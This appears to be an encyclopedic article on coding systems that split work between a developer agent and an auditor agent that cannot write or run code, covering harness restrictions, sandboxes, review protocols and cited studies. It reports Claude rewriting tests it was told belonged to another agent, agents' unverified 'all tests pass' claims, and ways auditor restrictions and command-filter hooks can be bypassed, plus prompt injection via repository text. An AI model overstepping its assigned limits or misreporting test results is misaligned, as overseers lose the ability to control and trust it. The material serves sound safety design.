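# Developer and auditor agents in coding tasks where only the developer can write and run code

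## The two roles and where the arrangement comes from

Some automated programming systems divide the work between two language-model agents. The developer edits the files and runs the commands. The auditor judges the result but cannot change it, and the work counts as done only when the auditor approves it. In the strictest version, the auditor cannot run anything either, so only the developer sees the program work or fail. The arrangement has no settled name. Engineers and researchers call the two roles builder and reviewer, executor and auditor, or agent and critic.

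Suppose a company's billing program rejects 29 February as an invalid date, and somebody asks such a system to fix it. The developer changes eleven lines in two files and hands them over with a note that ends "all tests pass". The auditor can read both files, and the change looks right. It can also read the tests but cannot run them, so it cannot tell from the note whether the developer ran every test after its last edit or only a handful before it. The auditor still has to answer yes or no. A yes is a sign-off, the recorded approval of one stated version of the work. If the fix turns out to be wrong, that sign-off was a false approval.

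### What the agents work with

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software that turns it into an agent. It gives the model tools, such as ones for opening a file or running a command. When the model requests a tool (a tool call), the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the task is over. The harness also sets the agent's instructions and, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, coordinates the checking before it accepts the agent's work. The same model can therefore be the developer in one session and the auditor in the next, with different tools.

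Commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer or part of one, so mistakes do no damage outside it. The project's files are kept in a repository, which stores a history of changes. Each recorded state is a commit with its own identifier, and a diff lists the lines that differ between two states. For the billing fix, the diff shows the eleven changed lines and where they are in the files.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that call the project's code and compare the answers with the expected ones. Running it produces printed output and an exit code, which is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Execution evidence is the output, exit codes and files produced by running the code. "All tests pass" is only a statement about such evidence. The developer can paste the printed output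 into its note to give the auditor more to read, but the auditor is then reading a copy supplied by the developer.

Zhang and colleagues ran seven coding models on benchmark tasks and found that only 6.2 to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. The final code may still have been tested, since an agent that edits ten times and then tests everything once would score 10%. But most intermediate versions went unchecked, and a test that passed during the session may have run on code that the agent later changed.

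### Three kinds of auditor

A text-only auditor sees only what the harness puts in its prompt, typically the task, the diff and the developer's note. If the changed lines call a function defined elsewhere in the project, this auditor has to guess what the function does. A file-reading auditor can open and search the repository, so it can look up the function, find the other places that call it, and read the tests but not run them. A running auditor can run the test suite or a check it writes itself, but it cannot change the work under review.

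When only the developer can run code, the auditor is either text-only or file-reading. The running auditor, which has the same duty but can also run code, is included for comparison. People use "read-only" for all three, often meaning only that the auditor cannot edit, so the types are easy to confuse.

The critic that Zhang and colleagues tested is a clear example of an auditor that can run code. It starts in a fresh context, without the developer's conversation, and receives the task together with the changes or, in some versions, the full record of what the developer did. It can run its own checks in the live sandbox but cannot modify the work, so it sends its findings back to the developer for repair. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the four versions of this review raised the average share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost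 of working without a critic. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, the gain was 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost. These averages include some failures, such as a 3.4-point loss for one model on SWE-bench Verified under one version, but the overall improvement is clear enough.

These numbers do not apply to an auditor that only reads. All four versions of the critic had the sandbox, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of running checks from the benefit of having a second model review the work afresh.

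### Human precedents

Accountants have long had one person approve a payment and another make it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the control rules for federal agencies, lists "Segregation of Duties" in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* under the principle on designing control activities. The separation is meant to keep any one person from letting an error or fraud through alone. An accountant who doubts a ledger can also write to the bank, but the auditor of the billing fix has no such second source of information.

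A closer precedent comes from software. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM had used for three years. A team of about four people inspected a program together, with fixed roles for a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. They met "just to find errors" and were not to look for solutions during the meeting. The moderator wrote up the errors, the coder repaired them, and the moderator checked every repair. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. An auditor agent that can object to code but not repair it, and that checks the code again after the repair, works in much the same way.

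Fagan's teams also worked by reading. They inspected the code after it first compiled without errors and before anyone tested the program's parts. In one systems-programming project, the inspections of design and code together found about two thirds of all errors that came up during development. For a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, the share was 82%, and no further errors appeared in six months of use. These shares are high for reading, but they cover two rounds of inspection by several experienced people and count only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. Fagan warned that IBM's results might not be representative.

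A more important difference is that Fagan's inspectors knew machine tests would follow and might catch errors they missed, while an auditor's sign-off may be the last step before the work counts as done.

Today, a programmer usually asks a colleague to review a proposed change (a pull request), and the change enters the main version of the project once the colleague approves it. Much of this review is reading, but a reviewer who doubts a claim can copy that exact version of the code to their own machine (check it out) and run it. Many projects also have a server that runs the tests on every proposed change and shows the result beside it. Designers of agent systems sometimes deliberately prevent the auditor from running code, because an agent that can run commands can usually change files as well.

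### The first agent systems

Researchers began assigning software roles to language models in 2023, and they disagreed from the start about who should run the code. In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (2023), Dong, Jiang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT play an analyst, a coder and a tester. The tester wrote reports on the code's function, readability and maintainability, but it only simulated the testing, without a compiler or test cases. Work stopped when the tester confirmed that no issues remained, or when the agents reached a maximum number of exchanges. The tester was thus a text-only auditor that could sign off on the code, although the coder did not run anything either. The team solved 29.9 to 47.1% more benchmark problems at the first attempt, in relative terms, than the model did alone, and the analyst's planning may account for part of that improvement.

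Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, modelled a small software company that used both kinds of check in turn. A reviewer first read the code and commented on it, and a tester then worked from the messages that came back when the system tried to run the program. They also measured the results of halting the process early. The share of programs that compiled and ran was 74% before the review, 81% after it and 88% after the testing, so reading and running added seven points each. These equal gains don't show that the two checks are equally good, because the tester received code that the reviewer had already improved, and whether a program starts up is a rather low bar. The testing phase had little effect on whether the program did what the user wanted.

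Nearly half (45.76%) of the errors in ChatDev's testing phase were ModuleNotFound errors, even though the reviewer had already checked the code and regularly complained about missing imports. Qian and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's tendency to overlook basics such as import statements. But Python raises this error when the interpreter cannot find a module that the program tries to import. Whether it can find the module depends partly on what is installed on the machine, which the source code alone does not show.

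The system in *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had five roles, including an Engineer that wrote the code and a QA Engineer that wrote tests and reviewed the code. In the first versions, the review was done by reading and missed errors. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues attributed this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things. They then had the Engineer write and run unit tests and try again after a failure, up to three times. This raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and by 5.4 points on MBPP, a similar set. On larger projects, the average number of human corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83. But the agent that wrote the code now also ran it, so anyone who reviewed the work afterwards would depend on the Engineer's account of the results.

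In *AgentCoder*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that Dong's simulated tester may miss many bugs because nobody executes the code. Their test designer, a language model, writes test cases from the task description without seeing the code, so that a mistake in the code cannot influence the tests. Their "test executor agent" is a Python script, with no model in it, that runs the tests and passes any error messages to the programmer agent. This comes close to an independent runner, a service outside the developer's control that runs fixed commands on a stated version and reports the result. With GPT-4 as the test designer, only 89.6% of the tests for HumanEval were correct.

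Huang and colleagues also compared the two systems on the same underlying model, GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, Dong's simulated-tester system solved 74.4% of the problems and AgentCoder solved 79.9%. On a stricter edition of the benchmark, which adds more than 100 test cases per problem, Dong's system fell to 56.1% and AgentCoder to 77.4%. Dong's system lost 18 points and AgentCoder less than three, which suggests that much of the code that satisfied the simulated tester was wrong. The comparison is not controlled, because the systems also differ in their prompts and roles, and Huang and colleagues took the scores for Dong's system from its own publication. Still, prompts alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

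### How common agent review is now

Ordinary companies have since adopted the practice, first described in research papers, of having agents review agents' work. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the practice appearing widespread.

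The 47% also depends on the survey question. In another 2026 report, LeadDev found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. Neither figure separates agents that can run the code from agents that only read it, so the 47% can't be taken as the share of companies with a text-only or file-reading auditor.

Agent review mostly supplements human review. In the survey that Kerner describes, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The human review is not always close, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes the tests. Asked who is responsible for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

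## How the auditor is kept from writing and running code

A harness can prevent the auditor from changing files and running programs, but several common settings prevent only file changes. The weakest restriction is an instruction in the auditor's prompt, and the strictest systems also monitor the files for changes while the auditor works. Engineers often combine several restrictions.

### Instructions and tool lists

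The simplest approach is to tell an agent what it must not touch. *Building With Two LLM Agents in Deliberately Separated Roles* (Olsen, 2026) describes rebuilding a document-search program with Anthropic's Claude as the developer and OpenAI's Codex as the auditor. Codex also wrote and ran all the tests, so this auditor could run code and had some files of its own. Every prompt to Claude began with a list of what belonged to Codex, including the tests.

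Claude broke the rule at the second milestone. Codex's review required the code to raise an error instead of returning a status value, but Codex's earlier tests still checked for the status value. Claude could not follow the review without breaking those tests, so it rewrote three of them and added a fourth. Nothing in the workflow stopped it, but Olsen happened to be watching the screen, interrupted it and had it undo the edits. No harm was done, and Codex later judged the new tests stronger than its own, but Claude had broken the instruction as soon as it conflicted with the task. An auditor could easily make the same mistake by fixing a one-line bug instead of reporting it.

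A tool list is firmer, because an agent without an editing tool cannot request an edit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets its main agent start subagents, which are helpers with their own context and tools. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents two settings for restricting them. The `tools` setting lists what a subagent may use, and `disallowedTools` removes tools from the set it would otherwise inherit. The example code reviewer is a file-reading auditor, with only `Read`, `Glob` and `Grep`, which open files, find them by name and search their text.

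This restriction is easy to undo. A subagent with no `tools` line inherits every tool available to subagents. The line `disallowedTools: Write, Edit` removes the two editing tools but leaves `Bash`, which runs shell commands. Claude Code ignores unrecognised setting names without reporting an error, so an auditor keeps all its tools if the name of its only restricting setting is misspelled. The `memory` setting, which lets a subagent keep notes between sessions, automatically enables `Write` and `Edit`.

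A short `tools` list is safer than the alternative of putting the auditor in `plan` mode, which Anthropic describes as read-only exploration. If the main session automatically accepts edits or skips permission prompts, Claude Code ignores the auditor's own setting and runs it in the main session's mode. This is likely to happen by accident, because people choose those modes to let the developer work without interruption.

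### Why a shell blurs the line

An auditor with a shell can print or search files, but it can also run any other program on the machine. Even commands commonly used to read files can change them. `sed` prints selected lines of a file, but with one extra option it rewrites the file. `find` lists files, but it can also delete them or run a program on each one.

Anthropic describes one of its example agents, "safe-researcher", as unable to edit or write files. The agent has `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob` and `Bash`. None of these is an editing tool, but a Bash command can overwrite a file unless another rule blocks it.

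Tests are even harder to classify, because running them is a way to inspect the project but also executes its code, with whatever effects that code has. Python's usual test tools leave compiled files and a cache in the project folder. The billing program's tests might insert invoices into a database, and if those rows aren't removed, the next run may give a different result. So in many projects, an auditor that is allowed to run tests but not to write anything can't run them without breaking the rule.

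Claude Code can also filter shell commands with a `PreToolUse` hook, a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. In Anthropic's example, the hook blocks any command containing one of seven database words, such as INSERT or DELETE. But the hook checks only the text of the command, so the auditor can still run a Python script with a DELETE inside it. On macOS and Linux, the hook also fails and blocks nothing if its script lacks execute permission. If the subagent's file belongs to a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, Claude Code still starts the subagent but skips the hooks in that file, which leaves the auditor's shell unfiltered.

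### Read-only sandboxes

A sandbox works at a lower level than the command's text, because the operating system blocks the write itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the project. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the limits. When limits apply, they also cover programs that Codex starts, including git and test runners.

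OpenAI also has a newer system of permission profiles in beta. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the built-in `:read-only` profile uses the sandbox features of macOS, Linux or Windows to block writes by the commands that Codex runs. A read-only mount protects a single folder in a similar way, by attaching it so that every write to it fails.

A profile like this blocks writes but not execution. The auditor could still run a program that only calculates and prints, which is enough for some test suites. Suites that need to create a temporary file or a test database will fail even if the code under review is correct, and an auditor that doesn't realise why may report those failures as bugs.

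Codex can also act outside the sandbox if a request to do so is approved, and the profile then no longer governs that action. The user normally decides on these requests, but a setting called `auto_review` sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent, so one model may grant another model's request for more access. Under the approval policy `never`, Codex doesn't make these requests.

Tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services) have separate controls too. An auditor connected to the company's customer database could change a record there even if every project file were locked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always asks for approval before a connected tool makes a call that the tool labels as destructive. This safeguard depends on the tool's author labelling the call correctly.

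If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses it and ignores the default profile. A forgotten line in one file could therefore disable a profile that hides `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords. Administrators can restrict the choice of modes for everyone. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration that permits only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, which is still too permissive for an auditor because `workspace-write` allows edits.

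Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested whether such restrictions hold when an agent is explicitly told to write. They tested Claude Code and Codex in five disposable repositories each. Before and after each trial, they compared the list of files and the hash of an existing file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Claude Code had no writing tools in this test, and none of its repositories changed. Codex, in read-only mode, attempted both file edits and shell writes in all five trials, but every attempt failed and no repository changed.

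The Codex result is more useful because that agent had tools it could try to write with. It tried as soon as the prompt asked, so only something outside the model kept the files intact. Xu and Chen could not establish what that was, because the log recorded the failures but not the reasons for them. They also tested only one version of each tool and the most direct ways of writing, so their result doesn't show what happens with a connected database, an approved exception or a test suite that writes as it runs. Five trials are also few, since a barrier that failed 30% of the time would still block all five attempts about one time in six.

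### A separate copy of the repository

The harness can also let the auditor write, but only in a copy of the code. In Claude Code, the setting `isolation: worktree` gives a subagent a temporary git worktree, a second working folder of the same repository. The auditor can run the tests there, ignore the caches they leave behind, and add a line that prints an intermediate value, all without changing the developer's files. This suits an auditor that runs code much better than a read-only sandbox does.

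By default, however, the worktree starts from the repository's default branch, not from the version that the main session is working on. An auditor of the billing fix would then see the two files without the eleven changed lines. It might report that the fix is missing, or it might review the old code without noticing. To prevent this, the engineer has to choose the right starting version, and the developer has to commit its work first, because git fills a new worktree from a commit.

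Claude Code also has checks meant to keep the subagent inside its copy. A shell command fails if its working directory is the main folder. Bash commands are also blocked if they redirect git to the main folder or if their text doesn't make clear where git would act. Only the working-directory check applies to commands in PowerShell, the Windows shell.

Even if the auditor works in its own copy of the files, tests in both folders may use the same database, network connection and passwords. If the auditor's test run deletes invoices that the developer's tests depend on, the developer's next run fails, although neither agent touched the other's files.

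### Monitoring, and a full example

These barriers can all fail unnoticed, so a harness can also check whether anything changed during the audit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long computer tasks that includes such a check. An executor, an auditor and a manager take turns for up to 25 rounds. The executor is the developer, and the manager plans the work and records progress.

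| Role | Receives | Access to the computer | Returns | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The task, the record of progress and all audit reports | None | An updated record and the next subtask or decision | 5 minutes |
| Executor | The task, the record, the current subtask and the earlier audit reports it refers to | Can change files and run commands, or operate desktop programs | A report of what it did | 30 minutes |
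| Auditor | Everything the executor received, plus the executor's report | Can inspect but not change the work | An audit report | 5 minutes |

Each subtask comes with acceptance criteria and limits on what the executor may do. After the executor finishes, the harness discards the detailed history of its actions, so the auditor never sees the executor's reasoning or earlier attempts. The auditor may use the executor's report to find the right files or logs, but it must base its conclusions on what it finds on the machine.

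The auditor's report gives two separate judgements. The completion status is complete, incomplete or blocked, according to the acceptance criteria. The integrity status is clean, suspect or violation, depending on whether files changed unexpectedly, whether the results are genuine and whether anyone deleted something that had to stay. The manager marks a requirement as completed only when clean audit evidence supports it. The manager then orders another subtask, asks the user for information, gives up or declares the task done.

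The harness watches the task's files throughout the audit and records an integrity violation if it detects a change. After a violation, the auditor's report can no longer be used to mark anything as completed, and the manager can't declare the task done until the violation is resolved. This rule is sensible because a report by an auditor that altered the work may describe the auditor's version and not the executor's. But voiding the report doesn't restore the files, and the monitoring covers only files that matter to the task, so it could miss a deleted row in a remote database. Ma and colleagues don't report how often violations occurred, so it is hard to tell whether the monitor caught real problems or rarely detected anything.

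On command-line tasks, the auditor described by Ma and colleagues runs what they call non-mutating commands to examine files, logs, running processes and tests. In one task, the executor had to write a C program that produced the same image as a program whose source code it did not have. The auditor checked that the new program compiled and that its output still matched with the original program gone. Compiling normally writes a file, so "non-mutating" presumably means that the auditor leaves the executor's work unchanged, though it may write files of its own.

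Ma and colleagues compared the system with Claude Code working alone, with Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model in every role. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line, Claude Code alone passed 51.8% of tasks and the system passed 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the pass rates were 69.7% and 77.2%. The auditor accounted for 19.4% of the system's tokens (the units of text a model processes) on WeaveBench and 38.1% on Terminal-Bench. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

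These improvements are the result of the whole harness. The manager divides the work into smaller pieces, the executor starts each round with a fresh context, and failed work gets another round. Ma and colleagues did not run the system without its auditor in the main experiments or the appendix, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from auditing.

The results by category suggest that this kind of checking is easier in system administration than in data science. In system administration, where an auditor can look at installed programs and running services, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 59.3% to 88.9%. In data science it fell from 79.2% to 66.7%. Each figure rests on fewer than thirty runs. Ma and colleagues point out that data-science tasks can depend on hidden thresholds or scoring conventions, and that an agent which misreads the requirement may end up with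 "a confidently verified wrong answer".

### Why designers forbid execution anyway

One reason to forbid the auditor from running code, even when a harness can give it a copy and watch the files, is to keep the work exactly as the developer submitted it. If the auditor's test run regenerates a file and nobody notices, the auditor may sign off on a version that the developer never submitted. An auditor that only reads avoids this problem but never sees the submitted version run. Running the code in a separate copy would also avoid it and let the auditor learn more, as long as somebody prepares the copy correctly.

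Security is a stronger reason. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that an agent may treat text in a repository as instructions. An attacker can hide such text in a bug report, a comment or a README file. Running the project is more directly dangerous because installing, building or testing software can start scripts automatically. An attacker who proposes a change only needs the auditor to try it out. OWASP is especially concerned about review agents on shared servers, which often have access to an organisation's passwords and can leak them.

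An auditor without a shell or other means of acting is much less useful to an attacker. Hostile text can still cause it to approve code it should reject, but the auditor can't run the attacker's commands. The developer's note is a possible source of such text, since OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input for the next. The drawback is that the auditor can't observe an installation script as it runs. If it also has no network access, it can't look up what the script would download or check whether a new package exists. OWASP recommends checking that packages exist because language models sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names for malicious packages.

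Forbidding the auditor from running code only partly protects secrets. It stops the auditor from running a program that reads passwords from its environment and sends them elsewhere. But the auditor can still open a password file, and the harness then sends the contents to the company that runs the model. OWASP notes that listing a file in `.gitignore`, which keeps it out of the repository's history, does not prevent an AI tool from reading it. Blocking that access takes a separate rule, such as the one in OpenAI's example profile that denies access to every `.env` file. Such a rule can also hide settings the auditor needs. If the billing program takes its time zone from a `.env` file, the auditor can't tell which date the program will put on an invoice issued near midnight on 29 February.

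Some side effects reach beyond the machine. The billing tests might send emails or create charges in a payment company's test account, and these effects would double if the auditor ran the tests too. Without running them, though, the auditor knows the outside service only through the code that calls it. It can see which date format the program sends but not whether the payment company accepts that format.

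The last reason is that running tests takes setup and time. It requires an installed copy of the project, with its libraries and often a database, and large test suites take longer than the five minutes per round that Ma and colleagues allowed their auditor. An auditor that only reads needs just the files, or just a prompt, and can start at once, but any test results it sees will have come from someone else's run.

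## The exchange from submission to sign-off

The auditor depends on what the developer hands over, so the agents need fixed rules for what they exchange and when the work counts as done. Systems differ in the details, but a complete exchange has six steps. The words in capitals show the state of the work after each step.

1. A person fixes the task and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the finished work must meet (OPEN).
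2. The developer does the work and hands over a submission, which contains the task, a frozen copy of the changes, the developer's claims and its evidence (SUBMITTED).
3. The auditor returns numbered findings. Each finding is one objection, with a location and a required response (FINDINGS RETURNED).
4. The developer answers every finding, either by changing the work or by giving a reason not to (FINDINGS ANSWERED).
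5. The auditor examines the new version together with the answers (RE-AUDITED). If any findings remain, the work goes back to step 4.
6. The auditor signs off on the version in front of it (SIGNED OFF), or the agents reach the round cap, the maximum number of review rounds, and the dispute goes to a person (ESCALATED).

In pseudocode:

```
task, criteria = person.fix_task()                     # OPEN
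work, answers = developer.build(task, criteria), none

repeat up to ROUND_CAP times:
    submission = harness.freeze(task, criteria, work, answers)  # SUBMITTED
    findings = auditor.review(submission)  # FINDINGS RETURNED or RE-AUDITED
    if the review failed or the submission arrived incomplete:
        return ESCALATED
    if findings is empty:
        return SIGNED_OFF(submission)
    work, answers = developer.respond(findings)        # FINDINGS ANSWERED
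    if the answers skip, repeat or invent a finding:
        return ESCALATED

return ESCALATED(findings, answers)
```

From the second round on, `findings` holds any new objections and any old ones that the developer's answers did not settle. The sign-off covers only the submission frozen in the same round.

The check for an incomplete submission is easy to leave out. In a test, a simulated auditor received only 1% of its input and returned a clean verdict, which an early version of Xu and Chen's harness recorded as a completed review.

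### What the developer hands over

A useful submission has six fields, and each one lets the auditor do something it otherwise could not.

| Field | Contents | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | The commit from which the changes count | Tell the developer's lines from the ones that were already there |
| Recorded diff | A frozen copy of every change since the starting version | Know which work it is judging if the developer keeps editing |
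| Acceptance criteria | The conditions for accepting the work | Show that the work fails the task, as opposed to merely looking odd |
| Commands run | The exact test commands, in order | Tell a full test run from a run of a few chosen tests |
| Full output | Everything the commands printed, with exit codes | Notice skipped tests, warnings or an early failure that a summary leaves out |
| Known gaps | What the developer did not do or did not test | Tell a deliberate omission from an oversight |

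The recorded diff has to include untracked files (new files not yet added to git), which a plain `git diff` omits. Without them, the auditor might complain that the billing fix has no leap-year test when the developer put one in a new file, or it might miss a new file that breaks something.

The acceptance criteria work best if they also name the evidence that will show whether the work meets them. The lecture *Coding agent fundamentals*, from the University of Texas at Austin, advises naming this evidence before the agent edits anything, because people tend to accept a result when they liked the plan. For the billing fix, the person might ask for one test that the program accepts 29 February 2028 and another that it rejects 29 February 2027. The auditor can then look for both tests and their output.

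### The Texas review protocol

In Emmett Witchel's *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026), students have agents from two companies review each other's work. A student working in Codex types "Do a Claude review", and a script runs the review with Claude as the auditor. Students working in Claude Code can ask for a Codex review in the same way. The rules come from the lecture *Models should verify each other*.

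The auditor receives a review instruction containing the acceptance criteria, and a recorded diff of all committed, staged (marked for the next commit), unstaged and untracked changes since a chosen starting version. It can also read the current files but not change them. It still needs the diff, which stays fixed, because the developer may edit a file during the review.

This auditor therefore gets the first three fields of the table but not the commands, the output or the known gaps, so it sees evidence from running the code only in the developer's answers. The lecture also warns against passing on the developer's diagnosis, which could steer the auditor towards the same conclusion.

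Every finding has a class and a severity. The class is "premise" if the requested goal or an assumption is wrong, "quality" if the work has a concrete defect, and "tooling" if the problem is outside the developer's working folder. The severity determines what the developer must do. A blocker prevents acceptance until someone resolves it. For an "improve" finding, the developer must make a change, investigate or provide evidence. The developer only has to acknowledge a nit.

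The developer sorts its answers under four headings: addressing, pushing back, investigating and acknowledged. Each finding number must appear exactly once, and a missing, repeated or invented number invalidates the whole memo. This rule stops the developer from fixing some findings and silently dropping others, and a simple script can enforce it.

The software project Bernstein documents a similar check, which blocks a merge until every must-address finding has either a commit that cites the finding's number or an acknowledgement with a short reason. But a commit can cite the right number without fixing anything, so a check like this proves only that the developer answered.

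### The cache-key case in two rounds

The lecture's example is a program that serves several customers, called tenants, and keeps recent results in a cache, where it looks up each one by a key. If the key contains only a user number, user 7 at one company and user 7 at another share an entry, and one may see the other's data. The developer's task is to fix the key. It edits `src/cache.py`, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports that all tests pass and the fix is correct.

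The auditor's first review contains three findings:

| Finding | Class and severity | What the auditor requires | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users of different tenants still share entries | Quality, blocker | Add the tenant to the key, and test for collisions | Addressing: will do both |
| 2. No test has two tenants with the same user number | Quality, improve | Add such a test | Pushing back: the test exists |
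| 3. The documentation is unclear about the key | Quality, nit | Clarify the key format | Acknowledged |

The developer is specific in rejecting finding 2. It names the test, `test_tenant_isolation`, and explains that the test creates user 7 under tenants A and B and requires separate entries. It also says the test fails against the old key, which matters because a test that passes with or without the bug is no evidence of a fix.

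Human programmers reject findings on similar grounds. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of replies to AI reviewers, one programmer answered a warning with "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 4.7% of 17,500 rejected comments by the CodeRabbit reviewer were requests for something that the code already had or that somebody was already handling.

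In round two, the auditor has to check the reason the developer cited. It can read the new diff to see whether the key now contains the tenant, and open `test_tenant_isolation` to confirm that the test uses two tenants and one user number and compares the entries. These checks are enough for finding 3. If the auditor is satisfied, the work goes to a person for final approval, as this protocol requires.

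The auditor cannot see the tests pass or the old key fail. It can infer the failure from the code, since both users would have had the same key. But this assumes that the test runner picks up the test and that no setup code empties the cache between the two users, so at this step the auditor has to take the developer's word.

The example also leaves unclear when the developer added `test_tenant_isolation`, which shows how much the audit depends on the developer's word. If the test was in the first submission, it should have failed, because according to finding 1 the key still lacked the tenant. Yet the developer had reported that all tests passed. Perhaps the developer added the test only after the review, in which case finding 2 was correct when the auditor wrote it. Comparing the two recorded diffs would show whether that happened. If the test was there from the start, either finding 1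 or the developer's report was wrong, and the auditor can only reread the key and ask which tests the developer ran.

The auditor thus relies on the developer twice in the six-step procedure, for the test results in step 2 and for the behaviour of the repaired code in step 5. According to the University of Texas at Austin lecture, evidence rather than argument should settle disagreements, but when the two agents dispute a bug, the developer tries to reproduce the failure. Nous Research instructs a reviewing agent to state how to reproduce each defect. An auditor that can only read code can predict how a defect reproduces but can't confirm it.

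### A harness that controls the state

The Texas format relies heavily on agents filling in a memo correctly. The harness can instead keep the official state of the work, as *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes. This system organises security audits of whole repositories, with 26 tasks and 95 checks, but leaves tests of the running application for future work. Its rules for changing state would work equally well for a developer and an auditor.

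No agent can change the state directly. It sends a structured request, and the harness checks whether the current state permits it. While a task is `todo`, the harness accepts only a request to claim it. The task then moves to `in_progress`, and only the agent that claimed it can complete it, by sending its verification checks and any files it may write. The agent must also state what status it believes the task has, so the harness can reject requests based on outdated information. The harness rejects any other request before it takes effect and records accepted requests in an append-only log.

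An auditor that ends a long review with "this all looks fine" has therefore not signed off. A looser harness that searches the reply for the word "approved" might count "this cannot be approved yet" as a sign-off.

The rules also make a finished task final. If someone later finds a defect, the correction goes through a new issue, and the log keeps the earlier approval.

These rules cover the order, ownership and format of a request, but not whether its claims are true. A developer could claim a task, do the work and complete it with a list of tests it never ran, and the request would still satisfy the rules. Dos Santos Filho acknowledges that poorly chosen checks can also produce an orderly audit with little substance.

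*ESAA-Security* describes a plan for testing the system but reports no results. The general system it builds on has run two projects, one with 9 tasks and one with 50. When dos Santos Filho (2026) described them in *ESAA*, 31 of the 50 tasks were finished. The harness rejected no output in either project. This may be because the format keeps agents within the rules, but it also means that neither project tested the harness's refusals.

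### When the agents cannot agree

An exchange can go on indefinitely if the auditor keeps rejecting good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five language models on judging, without running tests, whether code met its written requirements. The models frequently rejected correct code. Prompts that also asked for an explanation and a repair could sharply increase wrong rejections, although they reduced wrong approvals. Findings in the Texas format similarly contain a reason and a required action, so the format may make an auditor more inclined to object.

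The developer can prolong the exchange too. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor clean code, that is, to improve its structure without changing what it does. Over 3,000 turns with five models, the agents left the code alone only 454 times. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, and in later turns the agents sometimes deleted parts and then wrote them again. The simulated user never gave a target or a reason, so the results apply more to vague findings such as "this could be cleaner" than to a finding with a line number.

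A dispute can also end too early because the developer gives in to a wrong finding. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Gemini-based coding agents that could run their own tests. Simulated users complained about working code without naming a failing case, and the agents made needless edits after 56 to 80% of these complaints. Most of the edits seem to have been harmless. In the two models for which figures are available, the complaints led the agent to break something that worked in 5.0% and 7.9% of cases. But even a harmless edit means the auditor has to read a new version.

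Telling the developer to stand firm creates the opposite problem. In a small test, one model given such instructions left the code unchanged after 54 to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Bui had more success with agents that wrote down their claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint, which cut the needless edits to between 23 and 50%.

The record helped much more when agents wrote it before reading the complaint. In a separate test on finished documents such as reports, agents spoiled 54.7% of the good ones after a mistaken complaint. The rate fell to 12.0% when they had written the record beforehand, but only to 45.3% when they wrote it after reading the complaint. The agents also needed a rule for using the record, since the record alone did not help in code review. A submission with claims and evidence is already a record of this kind, so a harness could require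 the developer to consult it before answering. It is uncertain whether this would work against an auditor, because Bui's users were mostly vague and a wrong finding that cites a line may be more persuasive.

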